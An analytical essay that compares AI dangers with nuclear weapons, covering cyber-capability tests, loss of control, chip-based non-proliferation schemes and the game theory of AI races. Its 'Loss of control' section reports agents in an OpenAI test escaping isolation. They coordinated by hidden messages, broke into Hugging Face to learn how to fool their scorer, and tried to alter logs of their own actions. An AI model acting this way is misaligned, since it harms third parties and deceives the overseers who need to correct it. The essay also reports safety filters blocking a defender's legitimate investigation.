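Cyberattacks do damage through the systems that people depend on. In November 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that the world might see an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He meant a worldwide power cut, or a hack that brought down the global payment system for a week. A long power cut would kill people, but the number of deaths would depend on the weather, the fuel in hospital generators and how fast engineers restored the supply. Hinton expects the world would recover.

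The best public tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model averaged 16. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that some weeks later a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A second simulation is built around industrial equipment, which makes it more relevant to attacks on power stations and waterworks. No model had completed it until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

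AI's cyber abilities are also improving quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. They did so well on the institute's longest tasks that it could no longer measure their limits, though it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

These networks had no one defending them and lacked much of the protective software that a real company would have. The model also lost nothing by setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it access to the network. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, and does not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. Skilled humans could already do in 20 hours what the model did, but AI makes such attacks cheaper, so someone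 who could never have hired a team of hackers might run a hundred at once. The tests are good evidence that AI could make break-ins more frequent and some evidence that it could cause a major blackout. They don't show that a cyberattack could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon.

### Loss of control

Misuse involves a person who intends harm, but AI could also do harm that nobody wanted by pursuing a goal in a way its developers did not foresee. Garton Ash notes that Hinton argues almost any goal gives an AI agent a reason to acquire power, since power helps with most things. A sufficiently capable system might then resist people who tried to switch it off. Nuclear weapons do not present this problem, although people have come close to using them by mistake.

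The most important evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using 898 problems, 198 of which its models had never solved. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck left messages for others in a shared software store, then found a way onto the internet and shared it. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

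The agents' motive was very narrow. They had already worked out how to produce an answer to any problem in the test without solving it, but they expected the automatic scorer to detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they also tried to alter the records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they expected, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused for this reason until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

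Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers. Members of one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

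Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how it sounded. In a small outside check, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They read about 1,300 transcripts from a single week that OpenAI had chosen. The attack was an extreme case of a familiar problem. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

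OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which is right in the narrow sense that it showed agents can organise themselves by the hundred, break out of a test and attack a third party for days without their developer noticing. Before July, someone could reasonably have doubted this. But the agents were not trying to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also relaxed its usual safeguards for the test, and once it understood what was happening, it could stop the runs and cut off access to the main model.

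To cause mass death from there, agents would have to keep running where nobody could shut them down, gain control of something lethal, and pursue a goal for which human deaths were useful or irrelevant. Some researchers fear that agents could begin by hiding inside an AI company and influencing the models it trains next. The July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which makes this easier to imagine. They did not use it to set up a lasting base, and nobody knows how hard that would have been.

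### More like nuclear winter?

The security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think that people who fear a sudden AI catastrophe are drawing on the wrong part of nuclear history. In *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they compare AI with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, cites a warning by the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon that even a small regional nuclear war could cause famine worldwide.

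Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack argue that AI, too, is already disrupting global systems through a series of uncertain knock-on effects. Disinformation makes people distrustful, social media algorithms polarise them, and fake images and video weaken their sense of a shared reality. They add that treating AI as a sudden, total threat encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

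The comparison with nuclear winter is right about reach and uncertainty. More than forty years after scientists first described nuclear winter, experts still disagree about how large a war would cause one, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) questions whether any threshold can be called safe. The comparison is weaker on intent and causation. Nuclear winter would follow from a war that particular people decided to fight, whereas nobody decides to erode trust in elections. Researchers can model how soot would cause cold and then famine, but they have no comparable model for estimating deaths from fake videos, and they cannot run an experiment that gives AI to half the world's democracies and withholds it from the rest. Polarisation also has many other causes, including social media algorithms that long predate the current AI models.

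Slow damage is therefore the most visible of AI's harms and the hardest to call catastrophic, but it could make a catastrophe worse. A government will struggle to manage a pandemic if its citizens believe nothing it tells them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. Hinton's pessimistic scenario includes wider inequality, mass unemployment and social tension, according to Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează*.

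### Waiting for a Hiroshima

One difference Klyman and Piliero list between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". This is a fair objection to treating the two dangers as equally well established. Physicists had calculated the bomb's power and confirmed it with a test in New Mexico three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 demonstrated it in war. There has been no comparable test for AI. The simulated break-ins and the July attack show abilities that might contribute to a disaster, but everyone has to guess at the remaining steps.

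People often draw a second conclusion, that governments won't control AI until something terrible happens. Klyman and Piliero note that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI governance won't require a similar catastrophe. A paper from Chatham House, the British think tank, argues that global coordination will require a major crisis. Garton Ash thinks even this is too optimistic, because companies would go on competing for profit and the United States and China for power. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at a Denver university, told Denver7 that people probably need a much more significant "flashpoint". Hinton almost welcomes a Chernobyl that would bring world leaders other than Trump to their senses.

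History gives little reason to rely on a disaster to bring about international control. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that within days of Hiroshima the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, demanded a world body with real power over the bomb. A 1946 book by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others made a similar case and became a bestseller. No such body took charge, and the NPT came only 23 years after the bombing. By contrast, the prospect of nuclear winter, which has never happened, helped persuade Washington and Moscow to reduce their arsenals, according to the Future of Life Institute.

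A government that waits for an AI Hiroshima before acting accepts the first disaster in exchange for better information. This may be reasonable for harms that a country can recover from, such as a day without card payments, since rules written too early may guard against the wrong thing and delay useful medicines. It is unwise for a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, where the first disaster might be too large to learn from. Many precautions are worth taking even if the worst fears are wrong. After its tests, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs, all of which are good practice regardless of the threat from AI.

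### What would reach a country that builds no AI

A country that trains no models would be exposed to almost all of these harms. An engineered virus would cross its border regardless of its technology policy, and the country's safety would depend on its laboratories, vaccines and hospitals. If developers lost control of a superintelligence, no country could count on being out of its reach. Disinformation and fake video would arrive through foreign platforms, but a government can do more about these because it can regulate what companies offer its citizens and teach people to check what they see.

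A cyberattack could also hit the country without any person choosing it as a target. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the agents attacked it anyway. A hospital or tax office abroad could be attacked in the same way, and might not learn who was responsible until a foreign company checked its own records. The AI tools it used to investigate might also fail. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. A smaller state can follow that advice without building a frontier model, and building one would not keep out a virus or a foreign agent.

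## Can the spread of AI be controlled as nuclear material is?

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. That made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face in July, but it also makes many people doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI from spreading. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than almost anyone expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within a decade, according to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval published in Russian. More than sixty years later, nine states have them.

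### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making either one takes large, specialised plants. Uranium is fairly common, but only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. A weapon typically uses uranium enriched to about 90% uranium-235, and reaching that level takes thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state must make it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

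IAEA inspectors treat this material much as auditors treat money. They compare the stock that a plant's records predict with the stock they measure:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 541 kg, 9 kg are missing. The IAEA estimates that a state could make a bomb from 8 kg of plutonium, so this gap would be serious. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's figure is 25 kg of contained uranium-235.

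Nuclear material can't be accounted for exactly. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kg, which is enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate. So besides checking the accounts, inspectors seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles.

A harder problem is material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had run a secret enrichment programme. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with an earlier dispute over how to show that something is not happening. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. Washington wanted seven, Moscow offered no more than three, and the treaty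 they signed that August left underground tests legal.

### What inspectors could count in AI

AI has several inputs, and they differ a great deal in how well anyone could keep track of them.

| Input | Can inspectors count it? | Can others copy it? | Can a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight | No | With difficulty |
| Chips | Yes, at known sites | Only with a very advanced factory | Easily in small numbers |
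| Data centres | Yes | Only by building another | The building, rarely; its use, often |
| Talent | Roughly | Over years of training | In part |
| Algorithms | No | Yes, almost for free | Yes |
| Trained weights | Only the copies a developer declares | Yes, perfectly | Yes |

Chips are the part of AI most like fissile material. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) suggests that governments could track the chips used to train models as they track weapons-grade uranium. Chip production may even be easier to control than uranium mining. Many countries mine uranium, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

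Control over AI chips weakens once they are on sale. They are small, valuable and legal to own in most places, and unlike nuclear material, they don't emit radiation that could help trace them if they go missing. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale.

Inspectors would also have to decide how many missing chips matter. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, a 90-day run of that size takes 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds), or about 32,000 chips. Pruet and colleagues put the American stock at more than five million chips, so an inventory would have to be accurate to about 0.6% to rule out such a run on uncounted chips.

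The number of chips needed also falls as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing needed each year, developers could train an equally good model with 8,000 chips after two years and 1,000 after five. The IAEA can keep its 8 kg threshold because the physics of plutonium doesn't change, but a chip agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and would eventually have to inspect universities.

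A data centre with 32,000 chips is hard to hide because it draws tens of megawatts, about as much as a town, and satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines. But finding it does not reveal what it is used for. Uranium enriched to 90% has very few civilian uses, whereas the same data centre could forecast the weather one month and train a model to attack networks the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed, which companies and armies would be very reluctant to hand over.

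Nuclear knowledge also leaked. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years to build the plant and enrich the uranium. An AI researcher who moves abroad may know a technique that lets the new laboratory get more out of every chip within weeks.

Accounting for stock, which reveals a theft of plutonium when the closing stock is too low, cannot reveal that someone has copied a model's trained weights, because the developer still has the original. The copy is also easy to carry away, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

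### How fast capable models spread

Model weights spread through theft, but many companies also publish them. Estimates in The Cipher Brief put China's open models three to seven months behind the best American ones, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare for a new capability. If an American company found in January that its newest model could take over a weakly defended network, then on those estimates a Chinese model with the same ability would become available for anyone to download sometime between April and August. A hospital that needs nine months to replace its old software would not finish in time.

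Estimates of such lags are uncertain because they usually rest on test scores, and developers can prepare a model for well-known tests. The lags also depend on companies continuing to publish their models, and a developer that catches up may decide to sell access instead.

Followers stay close partly through distillation, which means training a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. After "The patient's fever was", the teacher might give 60% to "high", 30% to "mild" and the rest to other words. Ordinary text would show the student only the one word that somebody wrote. With the teacher's full set of probabilities, *p*, developers can adjust the student's probabilities, *q*, to reduce the gap between them. They often measure this gap as the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible words,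 which is zero when the two models agree.

Customers of a commercial service usually see only the finished text, but they can request a lot of it. The student model then learns from the teacher model's worked answers to problems in mathematics or programming. At a price of, say, $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. The student's developer still needs chips and a decent model to start from, but avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced the teacher's skill.

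The owner of the teacher model can close suspicious accounts, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and limit how much each customer may ask. None of this is reliable, because a firm copying a model sends the same sort of questions as a firm using it. The surest defence is to keep the best model from customers altogether. Followers would then have to discover more for themselves, so their lag would probably grow, but smaller states that wanted to buy the model would be unable to do so.

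### Treaties for chips

Most proposals that borrow from the nuclear regime begin with chips, because they are the input that inspectors could best count. The *Foreign Affairs* article describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for an arrangement modelled on the NPT, in which only states that regulated AI well enough at home could have powerful chips. Latecomers could qualify by passing and enforcing good laws, whereas no state that missed the NPT's 1967 cut-off could ever join the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. Much would depend on who judged those laws. If Washington did, it could use access to chips to extract concessions on trade or defence.

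Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is named after Atoms for Peace, the plan President Dwight Eisenhower presented to the United Nations in 1953. Under that plan, countries would get nuclear technology if they agreed not to make weapons with it. According to Hatz, members of O'Keefe's scheme would commit to regulating the development of frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits broadly, and jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs to non-members. Sharing the benefits gives countries a reason to join, and the supply restrictions penalise those that don't.

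Critics of Atoms for Peace argue that sharing peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would otherwise have done without, as *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes. India is the best-known case. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974.

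The same danger would be greater with chips. The fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, so a supplier can provide fuel for electricity without providing material ready for use in a weapon. Chips have no equivalent of low enrichment, and one used to analyse hospital scans can also help to train a model that finds security flaws in a bank's software.

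Hosted access to AI is the closest equivalent to supplying reactor fuel. The supplier keeps the chips and the weights, and the customer sends questions over the internet and gets answers back. This spreads the benefits and lets the supplier refuse dangerous requests. But the supplier can also cut the customer off within hours, whereas a country with a nuclear power station can store a few years' fuel. Permission can also change, as it did when the United States limited foreign access in June 2026.

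The third idea, an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA, would fit either scheme. Chip makers could report every sale, owners could declare where their chips were, and inspectors could compare the two lists and visit the largest sites. This would work much like nuclear material accounting and would be quite feasible for new chips. The millions already sold would be harder to trace, as would anything a government built in secret.

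### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that all such schemes rest on a mistake. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, a group of suppliers that agree on who may buy. A cartel works only if it controls something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think no input to AI does.

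They accept that chips come closest to being controllable in the way nuclear material is. But they expect Chinese companies to reproduce the technology eventually, since export controls give China a strong reason to develop substitutes. They also expect better algorithms to get more out of ordinary chips, and think the present method of building AI with enormous amounts of computing may stop producing breakthroughs. If open models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. They conclude that export controls give a government time, which it must decide how to use.

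The argument against controls is convincing if the goal is to keep AI within a few countries for decades, but less so if the goal is only to slow its spread. A delay is useful if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems. Although no supplier in the chip industry can hold its position forever, nobody has yet found a quick way to replace ASML's chipmaking machines.

The value of AI is gradual, while that of the bomb is all-or-nothing. Horowitz and Kahn see this as another reason to abandon the nuclear framework, but it also makes leaks easier to tolerate. Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium could turn a state without a bomb into a nuclear power, whereas smuggled chips add computing power only in proportion to their number. A regime that missed 5% of chips could still monitor most of the world's largest training runs. The exception is a model that has already learned to do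 something terrible, such as designing a pathogen, because a single leaked copy may be enough to cause the harm.

Biological weapons offer some hope that countries can hold back a technology even when it doesn't depend on a scarce material. Germs reproduce by themselves, and the treaty that bans their use as weapons has no inspection system. The Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Even so, Trager thinks the ban has probably reduced the impact of these weapons, since scientists cannot admit to working on them and, when he wrote, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have any. But he adds that the ban was easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought germs were less effective than their other weapons; hardly anyone thinks that about AI.

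The *Foreign Affairs* article makes a different objection, that those who want to copy the nuclear regime overrate it. Pressure from the superpowers, and sometimes the cost of a bomb, held back many states more than inspectors did. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, even though it entitled them to keep their weapons. Governments that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure eventually got it. If the regime depended so much on pressure from two superpowers, an AI agency with excellent inspectors might achieve little while Washington and Beijing disagreed.

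Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Such bodies could make AI products safer and tests more comparable. But they would do little about developers that refused to take part, who are the main concern when it comes to the gravest dangers.

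### When companies own the technology

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control, whereas private companies build nearly all frontier AI. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, stresses that these companies have strong commercial motives and that public institutions struggle to keep up with them.

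Nuclear weapons have no mass market, but an AI company earns more as more people use its models, and some companies give the weights away to win users or weaken competitors. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* article's remark that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. The profit motive can also limit the spread of AI, because companies that spend billions on a model have a good reason to guard its weights. Several of the best models are closed for that reason.

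Private ownership also complicates treaties. A president who promises to limit missiles can order the air force to comply, but limiting training runs would require a law, enough votes to pass it despite the companies' lobbying, and inspectors with the right to enter private buildings. McNamara adds that Washington fears losing its lead if it regulates too strictly, and that AI specialists are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments. An AI inspectorate would need to hire such specialists, probably from the companies it would inspect.

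Control is still possible. Governments routinely inspect private banks, drug companies and nuclear power stations, and the few companies at the frontier of AI would be hard to hide because their locations are known and they use so much electricity. But an international promise to control AI would be only as strong as the domestic law behind it, and smaller states would have to trust an American or Chinese regulator whose decisions they could not appeal.

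### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed much stricter control of the atom than anyone in government now proposes for AI. An international authority would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, insisted that no great power be able to veto punishment for violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up. Neither side gave way, and the plan was never adopted.

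Researchers still disagree about why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in her review, blame the growing hostility of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Trager emphasises that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions.

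If the plan failed because it was unfair, a more generous American offer might have succeeded, perhaps one to destroy some bombs at the start. If Stalin could not bear foreign inspectors in his factories, or simply wanted a bomb of his own, no offer would have worked. The plan's failure alone cannot show which explanation is right, though the Soviet bomb programme was already well under way when Baruch spoke.

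The lesson about locking in a lead also needs qualifying, because the NPT locked in a lead and most of the world joined it. The difference is that Baruch asked the other superpower to accept an inferior position, whereas the NPT required this of everyone except the five states that already had the bomb. Trager thinks arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful. For autonomous weapons, he suggests authorising a few states to have the technology, since they would then want to stop it from spreading further.

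This history suggests that a chip-control regime designed to keep China behind in AI would probably fail, as the Baruch Plan did. A regime that the United States and China designed together to keep everyone else behind would have a better chance, but it would hold back countries such as Canada and Brazil.

### The haves and the have-nots

According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that schemes run by a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into tiers. Countries have long made the same complaint about the nuclear regime. The NPT at least offered states without nuclear weapons peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, and many of those states also had an ally's protection.

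An AI treaty could imitate the first part by offering hosted models, chips for approved uses, or a share of the profits. O'Keefe's second commitment is an offer of this kind. Its value would depend on the details, and the nuclear precedent gives some reason for caution. After India's test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules, so the right to peaceful technology came with more conditions than some countries thought they had accepted. A smaller state would want the treaty to specify its access in advance, including a minimum amount of computing and a notice period before anyone could withdraw it.

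Trager proposes security guarantees, like those some states have under the nuclear regime, for states that give up autonomous weapons. It is less clear what a guarantee would cover when the threat is AI in general. Help in repairing a hacked power grid would be useful and fairly easy to promise. A promise to retaliate against the hacker would be worth less, since the victim might not know who that was.

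The NPT's disarmament promise has no obvious counterpart in AI. The leading states could agree not to build certain systems, or to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. But according to their reviewers, Belfield's and O'Keefe's schemes would mainly have these states regulate themselves. The five nuclear powers under the NPT still have their bombs, so smaller states have reason to want obligations with deadlines.

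Smaller states may not have much to bargain with. West Germany or Sweden could have built an atomic bomb, so other countries had reason to offer them something in return for a promise not to. Very few countries could build a frontier AI model, and the rest get nothing for promising not to. The exceptions are the places that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. A chip cartel could not work without them, so they could demand access to frontier AI even with no leading model of their own.

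Open-weight models narrow the gap between states that develop advanced AI and states that don't. As long as companies publish models a few months behind the best, the government of Kenya or Peru can download one and run it without anyone's permission, if it has the chips. McNamara regards the ease of copying AI as good news for the world's poorest regions. A strict non-proliferation regime would have to end this access, because it could not let anyone download dangerous models. Smaller states would then lose the only form of advanced AI that no supplier can switch off, so they should demand major concessions in return for agreeing to such a regime.

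## What happens to a race when states treat AI as the next bomb?

A government that doubts anyone can stop AI from spreading may decide that its only protection is to get the most powerful version first. The same fear started the Manhattan Project. In 1939 refugee physicists warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed and the project continued.

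### How the framing changes behaviour

A state that sees AI as a weapon will want to hide its research, screen the researchers and move the work to guarded sites. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn that such measures could deter the best researchers, and that gathering the work in a few places would make it easier to destroy. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

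Secrecy would also have made the July break-in at Hugging Face harder to resolve. If the agents had escaped from a classified military programme instead of an OpenAI test, the victim's government might have blamed a foreign enemy, and the programme's managers would have had good reason to say nothing.

Military control might improve security, and a general may be no more reckless than a chief executive. But an AI that could overwhelm foreign armies could also overwhelm opponents at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would make a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it, and that a fast, secret project would leave legislatures and courts no time to design checks on them.

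The fear of coming second affects how much danger officials will accept. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials who would once have said "Better dead than Red" might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, instead wants the United States to race, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. That is true if the country knows how large its lead is and is willing to give some of it up, but a government that entered the race because it was terrified of losing may not meet either condition.

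### When does racing pay?

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when this fear makes racing rational. Two states each choose to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth +10 and losing −10. If both hold back, each gets +3 from trade and slower, safer progress. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the race is worth 0 on average. Each state that races also lowers both states' payoffs by *x*, the expected harm from a catastrophe, because an AI that escapes control would threaten both. The table gives State A's payoffs.

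| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3 | −10 − *x* |
| State A races | 10 − *x* | −2*x* |

If B holds back, A does better by racing when 10 − *x* is more than 3, which means *x* is below 7. If B races, A does better by racing too when −2*x* is more than −10 − *x*, which means *x* is below 10. This gives three ranges:

- Below 7, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. Both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
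- Between 7 and 10, each state holds back if it trusts the other to do so, and races if it does not. This is a trust dilemma.
- Above 10, holding back is better even if the other state races.

In the middle range, a state can hold back without fully trusting its rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival also holds back, restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than (10 − *x*)/3. At *x* = 8, a state must be about 67% sure that its rival will hold back, and at *x* = 9 only about 33% sure. Greater danger lowers the confidence a state needs, which makes imperfect inspections more useful.

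The expected harm *x* is the extra probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. If each racer adds a 10% chance, *x* reaches 8 only when a government counts the catastrophe as −80, eight times as bad as losing. A government that thinks nothing could be worse than losing would count it as −10, so *x* would be only 1 and it would race. If one government puts *x* at 5 and the other at 12, the first races alone, however much they trust each other.

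A smaller state with a 2% chance of winning could also enter the race. If it stays out, another state wins and the smaller state gets −10. If it enters, it gets 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−10), or −9.6. Entering therefore gains it 0.4 on average, before the cost of the programme and the risk it adds. If a catastrophe counts as −80, a programme that made one 0.5 percentage points more likely would cancel that gain.

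The calculation omits some good reasons to take part. A country with its own laboratory might get a seat in negotiations, better access to an ally's models or a firmer promise of protection. If these benefits reduced the harm from losing from 10 to 8, they would add almost 2 points to the value of entering, about five times as much as the chance of winning adds. A smaller state's best argument for a frontier programme is therefore the benefits it could get even if it lost the race. The calculation also omits some reasons to stay out, such as the possibility that a rival will attack the laboratory.

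### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions behind the case for racing, if both are true, make a race extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid an attack, all of them poor. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States might hide the project, but it would need enormous data centres. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side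 could risk slowing down for safety. Chinese spying would not solve the problem either, because it would erase the American lead if it succeeded and give China more reason to attack if it failed.

If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, the danger of losing control of it would also be greater. Such a lead would probably require a sudden leap in ability, which would give developers less time than gradual progress would to learn how to control the system. A system powerful enough to provide that advantage would also be stronger than any army sent to stop it.

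Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. On these figures, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even quite poor inspections could work.

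The result depends on the winner's payoff of 2. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even the winner would face war, loss of control and upheaval at home. Aschenbrenner thinks a comfortable lead would let the United States manage those dangers, so he would presumably set it above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, building it looks safer. But the 20% is a guess about what China will do, and an agreement that Washington could verify would lower it.

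Katzke and Futerman are probably too hopeful about detecting superintelligence projects. They think such a project would stand out from ordinary civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres, but companies also use those to train commercial models. They concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

### A model of a moratorium

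*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) turns the same dispute into a fuller mathematical model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything if *W* is 1. If an uncontrolled superintelligence is built, both states get −*C*. A state that pauses creates no risk of catastrophe, while a state that wins by racing has a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe.

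Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues define a boost, *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. When *σ* is 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and a state that races against an equally capable rival that has paused wins about 82% of the time. When *σ* is 0.2, it wins about 68% of the time.

For two equal states, their formulas reduce to two thresholds. A state will pause if it expects its rival to pause when

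*C* ≥ *W*/(2(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sW*/(2(1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) − 1

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause regardless if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

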